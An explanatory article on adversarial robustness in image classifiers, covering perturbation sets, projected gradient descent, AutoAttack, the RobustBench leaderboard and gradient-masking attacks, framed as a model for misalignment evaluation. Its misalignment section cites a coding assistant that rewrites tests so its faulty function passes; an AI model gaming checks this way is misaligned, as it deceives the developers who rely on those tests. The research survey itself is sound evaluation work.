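# What a formally defined perturbation set made possible in adversarial robustness, and whether misalignment evaluation can do the same

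## Adversarial examples, perturbation sets and robust accuracy

Adversarial robustness is the branch of machine learning that studies how models behave on inputs chosen to make them fail. Most of its results concern image classifiers, which take the pixel values of a picture and return one label from a fixed list. Much of this work uses CIFAR-10, a dataset of 32-by-32-pixel color pictures with ten labels, such as airplane, cat and truck. Each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value, so a picture is a list of 3,072 numbers. The classifier is nearly always a neural network, a formula with many adjustable numbers called parameters. Training adjusts these until the formula gives the right labels on a large collection of pictures. Clean accuracy is the share of new test pictures that the trained network labels correctly.

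A network with high clean accuracy can still mislabel pictures after small changes to their pixels. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) took pictures that a network labeled correctly and searched for the smallest change that would produce a wrong label of their choosing. They found a change that was hard to see for every network and every picture they tried. They got AlexNet, a well-known network of the time, to label several unrelated pictures "ostrich". They called the altered pictures adversarial examples.

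These changes have little in common with random noise. On MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, Szegedy and colleagues added noise so heavy that people could hardly read the digits, and the classifier still got 51% of them right. Adversarial changes less than a tenth of that size brought accuracy to zero. Testing on random inputs can therefore miss the problem. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) calculate that if a system fails once in a billion cases, a million random trials have less than a 0.1% chance of finding a failure. A deliberate search is much more likely to find one.

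### The perturbation set

In the widest sense, an adversarial example is any input built to make a model's output wrong. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, explain that this definition is hard to work with because it needs a judge who knows the true label of every possible input, and a search may run through thousands of candidates for a single picture. The standard solution is to start from a labelled test picture, allow only small changes, and assume that the label stays correct for every picture those changes can produce. The perturbation set is the collection of changes that the attacker may make, stated before testing begins. It limits the search and, under that assumption, also supplies the correct label for every input in the search, so nobody has to judge each one.

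Here x is the picture, y is its correct label, and δ is a change, a list of 3,072 numbers to add to x. The perturbation set S contains the allowed δ, and an attack succeeds if it finds a δ in S for which the classifier gives x + δ a label other than y. In most of the literature, S contains every δ whose size is at most ε (epsilon), as measured by a chosen norm. The l-infinity norm of δ is the largest amount by which it changes any single value. The l2 norm is ordinary straight-line length, the square root of the sum of the squared entries. Researchers call S a ball around the picture, although under the l-infinity norm it is shaped like a cube.

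An ordinary image file stores each color value as a whole number from 0 to 255. Researchers usually divide by 255 so that values run from 0 to 1, which makes one step 1/255. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, used this to motivate the l-infinity norm. They reasoned that a sensible classifier should not change its answer when every value changes by less than one step, because the file discards differences that small. The customary bound on CIFAR-10 is larger, at ε = 8/255, or about 0.031. A red value of 120 may go anywhere from 112 to 128, and all 3,072 values in the image may change at once, each up or down independently. Under the l2 norm, the customary bound on the same images is 0.5. An attacker could change one color value by about 127 steps, half the full range, or every value by a little over two steps. Croce, Andriushchenko and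 colleagues (2020), in *RobustBench*, adopted both bounds for a public leaderboard of robust models.

Suppose a classifier labels each point (a, b) by the sign of 3a − 4b. At (2, 1) the score is 6 − 4 = 2, so the label is "plus". To change the label, an attacker must move the point at least as far as the line where the score is zero. *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓp and Gaussian noise* (2018) gives a formula for this distance that applies to any linear classifier. Under the l2 norm, the distance is the score divided by the length of the weight vector (3, −4), which gives 2/5 = 0.4. Under the l-infinity norm, it is the score divided by the sum of the absolute weights, which gives 2/(3 + 4) = 2/7, about 0.286.

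Under the l-infinity limit, an attacker can change each input by up to ε. Lowering a by ε and raising b by ε reduces the score the most, by 3ε + 4ε. The score reaches zero when 7ε = 2, at the point (12/7, 9/7). Under the l2 limit, the best move is perpendicular to the line 3a = 4b and meets it at (1.76, 1.32). Both radii are exact, in the sense that no smaller change can flip the label and some slightly larger one does. At ε = 0.3, the original point is therefore robust under the l2 norm but not under the l-infinity norm, so "robust up to 0.3" is meaningful only if the norm is specified.

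Goodfellow and colleagues used this arithmetic to explain why image classifiers are so vulnerable. With thousands of inputs instead of two, the sum of the absolute weights can be very large, so changes too small to notice in any one pixel add up to a big change in the score. They tested a linear classifier that distinguished handwritten 3s from 7s with an error rate of 1.6%. When they moved every pixel by a quarter of its range in the worst direction, the error rate rose to 99%.

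A perturbation set is one part of a threat model, which states what an attacker may change, what they know and what they are trying to achieve. The attacker might aim for any wrong label or for a particular one. Carlini and colleagues point out that for a malware detector, perhaps the only error that matters is classifying a malicious program as harmless. Researchers conventionally assume that the attacker has the model's parameters and understands how any defense works. Cryptographers have long made the same assumption, on the principle that a system should stay secure even when its design is public.

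Carlini and colleagues insist on a stated threat model even when security is not a concern, because without one a robustness claim is either impossible or trivial to refute. It is trivial to refute if, for example, the attacker may replace the image with a different one. They concede that small-norm changes poorly match what real attackers do, but defend using them because they are well defined and because a model that fails against them will almost certainly fail against more realistic changes. The perturbation set also doesn't have to be a norm ball. For malware, the size of the change hardly matters, and the constraint is that the altered program must still work as malware.

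### Robust accuracy and the training objective

Robust accuracy is the share of test pictures that a model labels correctly under every change in S. S includes leaving the picture unchanged, so robust accuracy can never exceed clean accuracy, but it can be much lower. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026) examines a standard CIFAR-10 network with a clean accuracy of 94.78% and a robust accuracy of 0% at 8/255.

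The best-known remedy starts from a formula. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, proposed that training should solve

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim \mathcal{D}}\left[\max_{\delta\in S} L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y)\right]$$

In this formula, L is the loss, a number that grows as the network with parameters θ, given the altered picture x + δ, assigns less probability to the label y. The attacker solves the inner maximum by finding the change δ in S that makes the loss as large as possible. The expectation 𝔼 averages these worst losses over pictures and labels from 𝒟, the distribution on which the network has to work. The trainer solves the outer minimum by adjusting θ to make that average as low as possible. The label y is that of the original picture, and no term depends on what x + δ actually shows.

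Mądry and colleagues valued the formula because it specifies a guarantee before anyone chooses a method. If the worst loss over S is small for a given picture, no change in S fools the network on that picture, even if the change comes from an attack that nobody has invented yet. They could only approximate the inner maximum, using a stepwise search called projected gradient descent, and they trained the network on the altered pictures that the search produced. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the resulting network was 45.8% accurate against a 20-step version of the search. Its clean accuracy was 87.3%, compared with 95.2% for a network trained only on unaltered pictures. Later models do better on both measures. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compares 186 robust models with ordinary ones, and the most robust CIFAR-10 model at 8/255 reaches 75.28% robust accuracy and 93.6% clean accuracy.

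### Bounds from above and below

The 75.28% figure is only an upper bound on that model's robust accuracy. For a given network, list of test pictures and S, robust accuracy is a definite number, which anyone could in principle compute by trying every allowed change. But if color values stay whole numbers, 8/255 leaves up to 17 possibilities for each of the 3,072 values, and the number of altered versions of one picture can be 3,780 digits long. Better methods than enumeration exist, but Croce and colleagues note that the exact problem is NP-hard even for networks with a single layer, so no known general algorithm solves it in a time that stays manageable as the network grows.

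Researchers estimate robust accuracy by finding upper and lower bounds. An attack searches for a counterexample, an allowed input on which the model fails. If it finds one, the model is not robust on that picture, and anyone can confirm this by running the model once. If it finds none, the model may be robust on that picture, or the search may have been poor. The share of pictures that survive an attack is therefore an upper bound on robust accuracy, and a stronger attack tightens the bound by breaking more pictures, as *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent* (2025) explains. A certificate is a proof that no change in S alters the model's output for a given picture. The share of pictures that the model labels correctly and that have a certificate is a lower bound.

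If a model correctly labels ten unperturbed test pictures and an attack finds counterexamples for four of them, its robust accuracy on those ten is at most 60%. If a verifier, a program that searches for proofs of robustness, certifies five of the other six, robust accuracy is at least 50%. The last picture is undecided, so the true figure is either 50% or 60%, and only a better attack or a better proof method can settle which.

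The two-input classifier shows how a weak attack can overstate robustness. At ε = 0.3 under the l-infinity norm, the point (2, 1) has counterexamples, such as (1.7, 1.3), where the score is −0.1, but they fill only about one part in 860 of the allowed square. An attack that tried a hundred random points in the square would miss them all nearly nine times in ten, so the point would usually be judged robust. At ε = 0.25 no attack can succeed, because the allowed changes can lower the score of 2 by at most 7 × 0.25 = 1.75.

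The lower bound from certification and the upper bound from attacks are often far apart on real networks. Croce and colleagues leave certificates out of their leaderboard because the lower bounds tend to understate robustness badly, especially for networks not trained for certification. An attack alone can establish the true robust accuracy only when it succeeds on every image, as it did for the network that Salvatore and colleagues examined. The upper bound is then zero, so the true value must be zero too.

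### Does the label really stay the same?

All of this assumes that every image in the perturbation set around x should be labelled y. Szegedy and colleagues already relied on this assumption when they wrote that tiny changes to an image do not normally change its class. *Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality* (2025) makes it an explicit condition, so a change counts as adversarial only if the true label stays the same. The usual definition has no such condition and assumes that ε is small enough to keep the label unchanged.

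*Exploiting Excessive Invariance Caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2019) showed that a change inside the ball can alter what a picture depicts without altering the model's output, the reverse of the usual failure. The paper's simplest case is a digit classifier that first rounds every pixel to black or white. MNIST digits are nearly black and white already, so rounding removes most changes of less than half the pixel range, which makes the classifier extremely robust. But the same rounding can also make two pictures identical when people read one as a 1 and the other as a 4, and the classifier must then give both the same label.

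They then tried it on trained models. For each of 100 test digits, an algorithm found a similar-looking digit of another class and moved the test digit toward it, changing no pixel by more than 0.3. People read the result as a different digit in 21 of the 100 cases. The models in the study, including those built to be robust, almost always gave these 21 pictures their original label. An undefended model did just as badly, so this comparison could not show that robustness training caused the errors. The follow-up by Tramèr and colleagues has stronger evidence against robustness training. On the pictures that had changed class at the 0.3 bound, an undefended network matched the human label 33% of the time, and a network with Mądry-style training at that bound never did. This comparison used only about twenty pictures and would be weak evidence alone, but they also trained networks at a range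 of ε, and agreement with people fell as ε rose.

A network can be proven robust to a set of perturbations and still misclassify some of the perturbed inputs. Tramèr and colleagues took a network certified on 87% of the MNIST test set at ε = 0.4, meaning that for those digits no change within the bound could move the output away from the original label. One of them then edited 50 digits by hand, within the bound, until they looked like other digits. The network agreed with human readers on 12% of them. The proof was correct, but it established only that the output would stay constant, and many of the edited digits needed a new label.

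Every picture has some smallest change that turns it into a picture of something else. An ε above that size forces a robust model into error, and an ε below it leaves out larger changes that wouldn't mislead a person but may still fool the model. Tramèr and colleagues prove that designing a distance measure that avoids this problem is as hard as solving the original classification task. If a measure always placed pictures of the same class closer together than pictures of different classes, anyone could classify a new picture perfectly by copying the label of its nearest neighbor.

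Bounds of 0.3 and 0.4 are large, around 77 and 102 steps out of 255, and MNIST is an unusual dataset. The assumption holds up better at 8/255 on CIFAR-10, though not completely. In a trial in *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025), people spotted altered pictures more than 80% of the time at that bound, but a picture can be visibly altered and still show the same object. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) tested whether the original labels still fitted. The team's best model failed on 2,629 of the 10,000 test pictures under attack. Three members of the team and the language model GPT-4 tried to classify those altered pictures, and by the team's criteria 727 no longer fitted the original label. Some had become ambiguous, and others plainly showed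 a different object. Removing those 727 raised the model's score from 73.71% to 79.49%.

The study used only three raters, all from the same team, so the exact share could easily change with more. Still, an error of several percentage points in the field's standard measurement matters, and it matters more as models approach the ceiling it imposes. The measurement remains useful because everyone who reports a figure at 8/255 works with the same imperfect set, so other researchers can check or refute a claim about one model. The agreed set had to be explicit and close enough to human perception that the inherited label was usually correct, but it did not have to match perception exactly.

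### Misalignment

Misalignment is a model's pursuit of aims that its developers did not intend. A coding assistant that writes a faulty function has made a mistake, but one that rewrites the tests so that its faulty function passes may be pursuing an unintended aim. Misalignment evaluation tests whether, when and how often a model acts on such aims. Its inputs are whole situations, with instructions, documents, tools and long exchanges, and nobody has agreed on which situations count. There is also no original input whose correct answer carries over to altered versions, as there is with images. Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives*, find a similar gap in research on attacks on language models. They list standardized constraints on the attacker for image research but none for language models,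 and people also disagree about which outputs are harmful. Image researchers used their agreed perturbation set to build public leaderboards, attacks that refute a stated claim, and proofs that cover every allowed input. The question is which of these tools researchers can rebuild for misalignment, and what could replace the perturbation set.

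## Standard attacks and the RobustBench leaderboard

A leaderboard of robust models needs an attack that every model faces on equal terms. Most attacks on image classifiers are versions of projected gradient descent, the stepwise search that Mądry and colleagues used in training. It relies on the gradient of the loss, a list with one number per input value, which gives how quickly the loss rises as that value goes up. Under an l-infinity bound, the search runs like this:

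1. Start at the original picture, or at a random point in the perturbation set.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss at the current point.
3. Raise every input value whose gradient entry is positive by a fixed amount α, the step size, and lower every value whose entry is negative by the same amount.
4. If a value is now more than ε from the original, move it back to the nearest allowed value. This is the projection.
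5. Repeat from instruction 2 for a set number of rounds.

In the notation of the training objective, one round is

$$\delta^{t} = \mathrm{proj}_{S}\left(\delta^{t-1} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\left(\nabla_{\delta} L(\theta,\, x+\delta^{t-1},\, y)\right)\right)$$

where δ with the superscript t is the change after t rounds, and sign turns each gradient entry into +1 or −1.

The two-input classifier from the previous section labels (a, b) by the sign of 3a − 4b. This example again uses the point (2, 1), with ε = 0.3, a step size of 0.1 and no random start. The loss rises as the score falls, so each round lowers a by 0.1 and raises b by 0.1.

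| Round | Point | Score | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (2, 1) | 2 | plus |
| 1 | (1.9, 1.1) | 1.3 | plus |
| 2 | (1.8, 1.2) | 0.6 | plus |
| 3 | (1.7, 1.3) | −0.1 | minus |

The label flips at the third step. A fourth step would move the input to (1.6, 1.4), outside the allowed square, and the projection would return it to (1.7, 1.3). Following the gradient reaches this corner in three steps, whereas a hundred random guesses would usually miss it.

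Even here, a bad setting can make the attack fail. With a step size of 0.01 and 20 rounds, each input moves by only 0.2, the score stops at 0.6, and the tester wrongly records the point as robust. Neural networks are harder because the gradient changes direction from place to place, and the search can stall far from the worst point.

The search directly uses the form of the perturbation set. After every step, it needs to return to the set with little computation, which a simple formula makes possible for l2 and l-infinity balls. ε also gives a natural scale for the step size.

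### AutoAttack

Research teams used to choose the attack's step size, number of rounds and loss when they tested their own defenses, and poor choices inflated their scores. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, found inflated scores even in papers that tried to follow published guidelines. They blamed the lack of a test that worked without tuning for each new defense. They proposed AutoAttack, a set of four attacks with every setting fixed in advance.

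One of the four attacks is projected gradient descent with an automatic step size. It starts with a step size of 2ε, enough to cross the ball in one move, and checks its progress at preset rounds. If fewer than three quarters of the moves since the last check raised the loss, or if the best loss has stopped improving, it halves the step size and returns to the best point so far. This version beat the best of six fixed-step versions on 32 of 43 networks trained for l-infinity robustness.

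This attack uses the standard loss, cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network gives the correct label. The attack can fail at any step size because cross-entropy depends on the scale of the logits, the raw scores for each label that the network converts into probabilities. Multiplying all the logits by 1,000 changes none of the network's decisions, but it can push the top probability so close to 1 that the computer rounds the gradient to zero, which leaves the attack with no direction to search in. Croce and Hein found nearly all-zero gradients in a network by Atzmon and colleagues, and the attack worked once they divided the logits by a constant.

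The second attack therefore runs the same search on a different loss, the difference of logits ratio:

$$\mathrm{DLR} = -\,\frac{z_y - \max_{i\neq y} z_i}{z_{(1)} - z_{(3)}}$$

Here z with subscript y is the logit of the correct label, and the denominator is the gap between the highest logit and the third highest. If the correct label has a logit of 10 and the next two have 6 and 2, the loss is −(10 − 6)/(10 − 2) = −0.5. Multiplying all three logits by 1,000 does not change the loss. The loss is positive only when a wrong label has the highest logit. AutoAttack uses a variant that targets nine wrong labels in turn, which covers every wrong label on CIFAR-10.

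FAB, the third attack, searches for the smallest change that alters the label, rather than the highest loss inside the ball. It also uses gradients, but Croce and Hein included it because it often works where the loss gradient is misleading. The fourth, Square Attack, uses no gradients. It tries up to 5,000 random changes per picture and keeps those that help, based only on the network's output scores. It covers defenses that hide useful gradients without removing the counterexamples, a problem known as gradient masking.

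A picture counts as robust only if the network still labels it correctly under all four attacks. Croce and Hein wanted varied attacks, and their results for four networks show why. The networks are Mądry's, Atzmon's, one by Xiao and colleagues, and one by Pang and colleagues. The table gives the percentage of CIFAR-10 test pictures that each network still labeled correctly, at a bound of 8/255 or the nearly identical 0.031.

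| Network | No attack | Cross-entropy search | DLR search | FAB | Square Attack | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry | 87.14 | 44.75 | 44.28 | 44.75 | 53.10 | 44.04 |
| Atzmon | 81.30 | 79.67 | 41.16 | 40.73 | 47.99 | 40.22 |
| Xiao | 79.28 | 39.99 | 32.34 | 79.28 | 20.44 | 18.50 |
| Pang | 93.52 | 89.48 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 35.82 | 0.00 |

On Mądry's network, the three gradient-based attacks gave results within half a point of each other. Pang's network would have seemed extremely robust if tested with the cross-entropy search alone, but two of the other attacks broke it on every image. On Xiao's network, FAB didn't succeed on any image, and Square Attack, usually the weakest of the four on CIFAR-10, was the most effective.

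Croce and Hein ran the bundle of attacks on 49 published networks that had no random components. For all but one network, the robust accuracy they measured was lower than the original paper had reported, and for 13 it was lower by more than ten percentage points. In the exception, the original team had already used a search that required much more computation, and the two figures differed by 0.03 points.

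Fixed settings make the attack somewhat weaker against any particular defense, because nobody adjusts it to that defense. But they also keep a team from weakening the test of its own model, even by accident, and two laboratories that test the same network should get nearly the same number. Croce and Hein recommended AutoAttack as a minimum test for new defenses, not as the strongest possible attack. It is still used that way. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) reports AutoAttack results at 8/255 for a new defense and describes the bundle as "widely considered as the most reliable" benchmark.

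### The rules of the leaderboard

Croce and colleagues built RobustBench around this test. They used the bounds of 8/255 and 0.5 for CIFAR-10 and an l-infinity bound of 4/255 for ImageNet, a collection of larger photographs with 1,000 labels. Entrants must have a public paper and give their trained network to the organizers, who run AutoAttack on it themselves. A team can be listed temporarily without handing over its network, but the organizers mark that entry as unverified and may delete it.

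The leaderboard shows two robustness scores: the AutoAttack result and the "best known robust accuracy", which is the lowest figure from any accepted evaluation. Outsiders can submit stronger attacks, including ones tailored to a single model. Every attack gives an upper bound on the same quantity, so the organizers can take the lowest without deciding which attack was fairer. This works only because every attack must stay inside the same perturbation set.

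The organizers also added a warning flag for cases where Square Attack, which sees only output scores, lowers robust accuracy by more than 0.2 points after the gradient-based attacks have finished. An attacker who can use gradients has more information and should do at least as well, so a drop that large means the gradients are probably misleading and AutoAttack may be overestimating robustness. Xiao's network prompted the rule. Its developers had reported 52.4% robust accuracy, which AutoAttack lowered to 18.50%. When the organizers ran Square Attack from 30 random starts instead of one, robust accuracy fell to 7.40%.

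They refuse three kinds of model, because they think no standard attack can test them reliably:

- **Models with zero gradients.** The digit classifier that rounds every pixel to black or white is an example. Rounding removes tiny changes, so the gradient is zero and the search can't move.
- **Models with random components.** Randomness makes the gradients noisy. The same picture can also get different labels on different runs, so robust accuracy itself needs another definition.
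- **Models that run an optimization loop on each input.** Some defenses search for a cleaned-up version of a picture before classifying it. Computing gradients through such a search is very expensive or impractical, and attackers usually have to design something by hand.

Croce and colleagues argue that defenses of these kinds often make gradient-based attacks harder without adding much robustness. They accept that the restrictions may bias the leaderboard and promise to lift them if someone develops a reliable standard test. Until then, they prefer accurate scores for fewer models. The leaderboard therefore needed both an agreed perturbation set and a restriction to models on which one fixed search works well.

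### The record so far

In 2021 the top CIFAR-10 entry at 8/255 was a network by Rebuffi and colleagues, with 66.56% robust accuracy. Bunzel's figure of 75.28% for the most robust model in July 2026 is the AutoAttack score of a network by Amini and colleagues. A tailored attack lowered that network's robust accuracy to 73.10%, which RobustBench now lists as its best known value. A network by Bartoldson and colleagues now ranks first, with 73.71%.

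| Network | Year | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack | Best known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | | 94.78% | 0% | 0% |
| Mądry | 2017 | 87.14% | 44.04% | 44.04% |
| Rebuffi | 2021 | 92.23% | 66.58% | 66.56% |
| Kang | 2021 | 93.73% | 71.28% | 64.20% |
| Bartoldson | 2024 | 93.68% | 73.71% | 73.71% |
| Amini | 2024 | 93.60% | 75.28% | 73.10% |

The two-point correction reverses the conclusion about Amini's method, which adds an operation to Bartoldson's finished network that suppresses small variations in its internal values. The addition raised the AutoAttack score by 1.6 points but lowered the best known accuracy by 0.6. Adding the same operation to another CIFAR-10 network raised its AutoAttack score from 71.07% to 72.08%, but the modified network's best known accuracy is only 68.94%. The RobustBench table for CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 labels, shows the same pattern.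 The modified network's AutoAttack score of 44.78% was corrected to 42.25%, below the 42.66% for the network without the addition.

Kang and colleagues' entry has a similar history. It built on Rebuffi's network and appeared to score almost five points higher. But attacking it with altered images computed on Rebuffi's network lowered its score to more than two points below the original's.

Large corrections like these are rare. Of the 98 robust CIFAR-10 models, only five have a best known score more than 0.2 points below their AutoAttack score. But three of the five are in the top seven, where an overestimate distorts the ranking most. For many of the others, the two scores may be equal only because nobody has tried a tailored attack.

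### The cost in clean accuracy

The leaderboard lists each robust model's clean accuracy but not that of a comparable ordinary model. Bunzel supplied that figure for 186 robust models from four of the leaderboard's tables. The gaps below are the average differences between the two accuracies, in percentage points. The last column excludes models that Bunzel had to compare with a similar architecture (the layout of a network's layers) because no figure was available for the same one.

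| Dataset and bound | Robust models | Gap to best ordinary model | Gap to same or similar architecture | Gap to same architecture only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, l-infinity 8/255 | 98 | 12.0 | 7.6 | 7.9 |
| CIFAR-10, l2 0.5 | 20 | 7.7 | 3.5 | 4.0 |
| CIFAR-100, l-infinity 8/255 | 38 | 29.5 | 17.5 | 14.0 |
| ImageNet, l-infinity 4/255 | 30 | 17.9 | 8.5 | 8.5 |

The gap to the best ordinary model exaggerates how much accuracy is lost to robustness, because it also reflects the older or smaller architectures that many robustness researchers use. The matched comparisons are fairer, but an exact match existed for only 90 of the 186 models, and for 10 of the 38 on CIFAR-100. The averages also include many early models. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the ten most robust models trail the best ordinary one by 5.9 points on average, about half the gap for the whole table.

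### Scaling laws

With a fixed test, researchers can ask how robustness depends on resources. Bartoldson and colleagues trained networks of eight sizes, from 6 million to 316 million parameters, on between 5 million and 100 million artificial CIFAR-10 pictures from image generators of varying quality. They then fitted formulas to the losses under attack. One had this form:

$$L = \frac{A}{N^{p}} + \frac{B}{D^{q}} + E$$

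N is the number of parameters and D the number of training pictures. The other letters are constants that the team estimated from the results, and B and E also depend on the quality of the artificial pictures. The first two terms shrink as the network and the dataset grow. E is the loss that remains however large both become. AutoAttack would have needed too much compute for so many runs, so the team used 40 steps of projected gradient descent, which typically gives a robust accuracy about one percentage point higher than AutoAttack does.

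The fitted formulas implied that the previous record holder, with 267 million parameters, was too large for its compute budget and had been trained on too little data. The team used the same budget to train a network with 79 million parameters, which reached 71.59%, about one percentage point more than the larger network. Training with a bigger budget produced the 73.71% record.

Their longer forecast has robust accuracy leveling off near 90%, which they put at about average human performance on the attacked pictures. Reaching human performance would take around 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, which they estimate would take 25,000 high-end chips 3,000 years. The ceiling exists partly because some attacked pictures no longer match their original labels. The forecast also extrapolates to roughly a billion times the computing used for their largest run, so the exact figure is very uncertain. It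 is safer to conclude that more computing alone won't solve the problem with current methods.

On ImageNet, scale still brought large gains. *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (2024) describes a network trained on DataComp-1B, a web collection of about a billion images, that beat the earlier AutoAttack records by 11.4 points under the l-infinity norm and 14.2 under l2. On CIFAR-10, Bartoldson's team still leads the leaderboard, which lists no paper later than 2024. The 2026 work on activation amplification tests its defense on much smaller networks, as an addition to existing training methods.

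### Does the test describe a real attacker?

*Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) criticized the rules that RobustBench adopted two years later. More than fifty papers on defenses had given the attacker a randomly chosen image and allowed only a small change to it, and many cited security as their motivation. Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real product whose attackers would face such a limit and couldn't find one. A person who wants a self-driving car to miss a stop sign can knock the sign over. Someone who streams a boxing match illegally can crop the video, because viewers will put up with it, and a spammer writes a message from scratch.

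Gilmer and colleagues also describe an attacker who keeps submitting unaltered pictures until the model gets one wrong. Robust training usually makes this attack easier because it lowers clean accuracy. Whether robust training is worthwhile therefore depends on how often attackers appear. If all errors are equally bad and every attacker stays within 8/255, Bartoldson's network makes fewer errors than the leaderboard's ordinary network once attackers supply about 1.5% of the pictures. Compared with the best ordinary model, which has 99.5% clean accuracy, the threshold is about 7%, assuming that model's accuracy also drops to zero under attack. These thresholds are low, but they assume the kind of attacker that Gilmer and colleagues doubt exists.

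Robustness inside the ball may also fail to extend beyond it. Mądry's MNIST network had withstood many attacks at a bound of 0.3. When Gilmer and colleagues changed only the background pixels, by any amount, the digits stayed readable but the network's accuracy fell to 0%.

Ian Goodfellow, who helped to introduce the norm-ball test and is one of Gilmer's co-authors, disagreed with part of the argument. In a passage under his own name, he pointed out that ordinary test pictures don't necessarily match real use either. For security, he thought it mattered whether an attacker can find an error easily, repeat it and use it against other models. Small-change attacks often meet these criteria.

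Croce and colleagues concede that robustness to small changes is "necessary but not sufficient", and that a good score doesn't make a model safe to deploy. An attacker who starts from the same pictures and can make changes outside the ball as well as every change inside it will do at least as much damage as one confined to the ball. A best known score of 73.71% is therefore also an upper bound on accuracy against the stronger attacker.

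The ranking has no such guarantee, because a model that does better inside the ball can do worse outside it. In an example from Croce and colleagues' software guide, an ordinary network correctly labeled 74.4% of 1,000 heavily fogged CIFAR-10 pictures, while three robust ones labeled between 22.0% and 38.8% correctly. Fog is an unfavorable case, and they note that robust training helps on average across many kinds of image corruption. *Auto-ART* (2026) tested ten models from the CIFAR-10 leaderboard under three norms and reports worst-case failures that testing under a single norm misses. Some of its perturbation bounds are very large, up to 0.3 under l-infinity. The original labels are much less reliable at that size, so failures there are weaker evidence against a model.

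A test for comparing methods doesn't have to resemble a real attack, though. Goodfellow and his co-authors meant the norm ball as a toy problem that was easy to evaluate, and hoped its solutions would carry over to harder problems. Gilmer and colleagues think that largely hasn't happened, but they accept that the number of papers using the norm-ball test shows how quantifiable rules help follow-up research. Bartoldson's scaling laws are a good example, because the team could fit one formula to hundreds of training runs only by scoring them all on the same perturbation set.

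## Adaptive attacks and the refutation of robustness claims

To claim that a classifier f is robust on a picture x with label y is to claim something about every change in the perturbation set:

$$f(x+\delta)=y \quad\text{for all } \delta\in S$$

The claim that a classifier keeps the same label for a picture under every perturbation in S is false if a single δ in S produces another label. Most papers claim a robust accuracy, which is the share of test pictures that the classifier labels correctly under every such perturbation. A team that reports 57% on 10,000 test pictures already admits failures on 4,300 of them, so a critic has to produce counterexamples for at least 4,301 to refute the figure. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, point out that the critic needs only one method that works, while the defender has to show that no method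 can.

Defenders therefore learn little from attacks designed for other defenses. They need an adaptive attack, which is designed for their defense with full knowledge of how it works. Carlini and colleagues call an evaluation that doesn't attempt one "fundamentally flawed".

Anyone who can run the model can check a refutation. The critic publishes the altered images, and a reader subtracts the originals, confirms that no pixel value changed by more than ε, runs the model and counts the wrong labels. The result holds however the critic found the images. An image outside the perturbation set may reveal a real weakness, but Carlini and colleagues don't count it as a break, because the defender never claimed robustness to it.

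Stanislav Fort and Balaji Lakshminarayanan proposed a defense called "ensemble everything everywhere". In late 2024, four researchers reported an adaptive attack that cut its robust accuracy to nearly zero with perturbations limited to 8/255. Fort (2025), in *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles*, found that the attack had exceeded this limit. It ran in up to 20 rounds, and each round measured its 8/255 from the previous round's result instead of from the original image. The largest change was about 15.8/255 after two rounds and could reach 160/255 after twenty. The attackers acknowledged the mistake. Because the limit was a number, the error could be shown by measuring the perturbations, without arguing about what counted as a fair attack.

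### Gradient masking

Many false robustness claims come from gradient masking, in which useless gradients make the search fail even though counterexamples exist. Athalye and colleagues studied defenses that mask gradients by design and found three causes: random components, steps such as rounding, and very long chains of computation, which can shrink the gradient to almost nothing or blow it up. These causes match the kinds of model that RobustBench later refused. To attack defenses with long chains, they searched only among pictures that the computation leaves unchanged.

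Their repair for rounding and similar steps is backward pass differentiable approximation, or BPDA. A computer finds a gradient in two passes. The forward pass computes the loss, and the backward pass works back to the input, multiplying by each step's rate of change along the way. Rounding has a rate of zero almost everywhere, which wipes out the result. The attacker keeps the rounding in the forward pass but replaces it with a smooth function in the backward pass. If the defense applies a step g that leaves the picture nearly the same, the simplest replacement is to pretend that g does nothing:

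$$\nabla_x L(g(x))\Big|_{x=\hat{x}} \approx \nabla_x L(x)\Big|_{x=g(\hat{x})}$$

For example, suppose a defender of the two-input classifier, which labels (a, b) by the sign of 3a − 4b, rounds both inputs to the nearest tenth before classifying them. The gradient is now zero, so a gradient-based search that starts at (2, 1) never moves. An attacker who ignores the rounding in the backward pass recovers the original gradient, and three steps of 0.1 in each input lead to (1.7, 1.3). Rounding leaves that point unchanged, and its score is −0.1, so the label flips.

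Thermometer encoding, one of the defenses that Athalye and colleagues attacked this way, replaces each color value with a row of ones and zeros. With ten levels, 0.66 becomes six ones followed by four zeros. Its developers combined it with Mądry-style training and reported 80% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a perturbation size of 0.031. Athalye and colleagues replaced the encoding's jumps with smooth ramps in the backward pass, and accuracy fell to 30%. Mądry's network, without the encoding, kept 47% in the same study. The encoding had made the network less robust, because the attack used in training was too weak to improve robustness much.

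For random defenses, the attacker averages the gradient over many draws of the randomness before each step, a technique called expectation over transformation:

$$\nabla_x\,\mathbb{E}_{t}\left[L(t(x))\right]\approx\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\nabla_x L(t_i(x))$$

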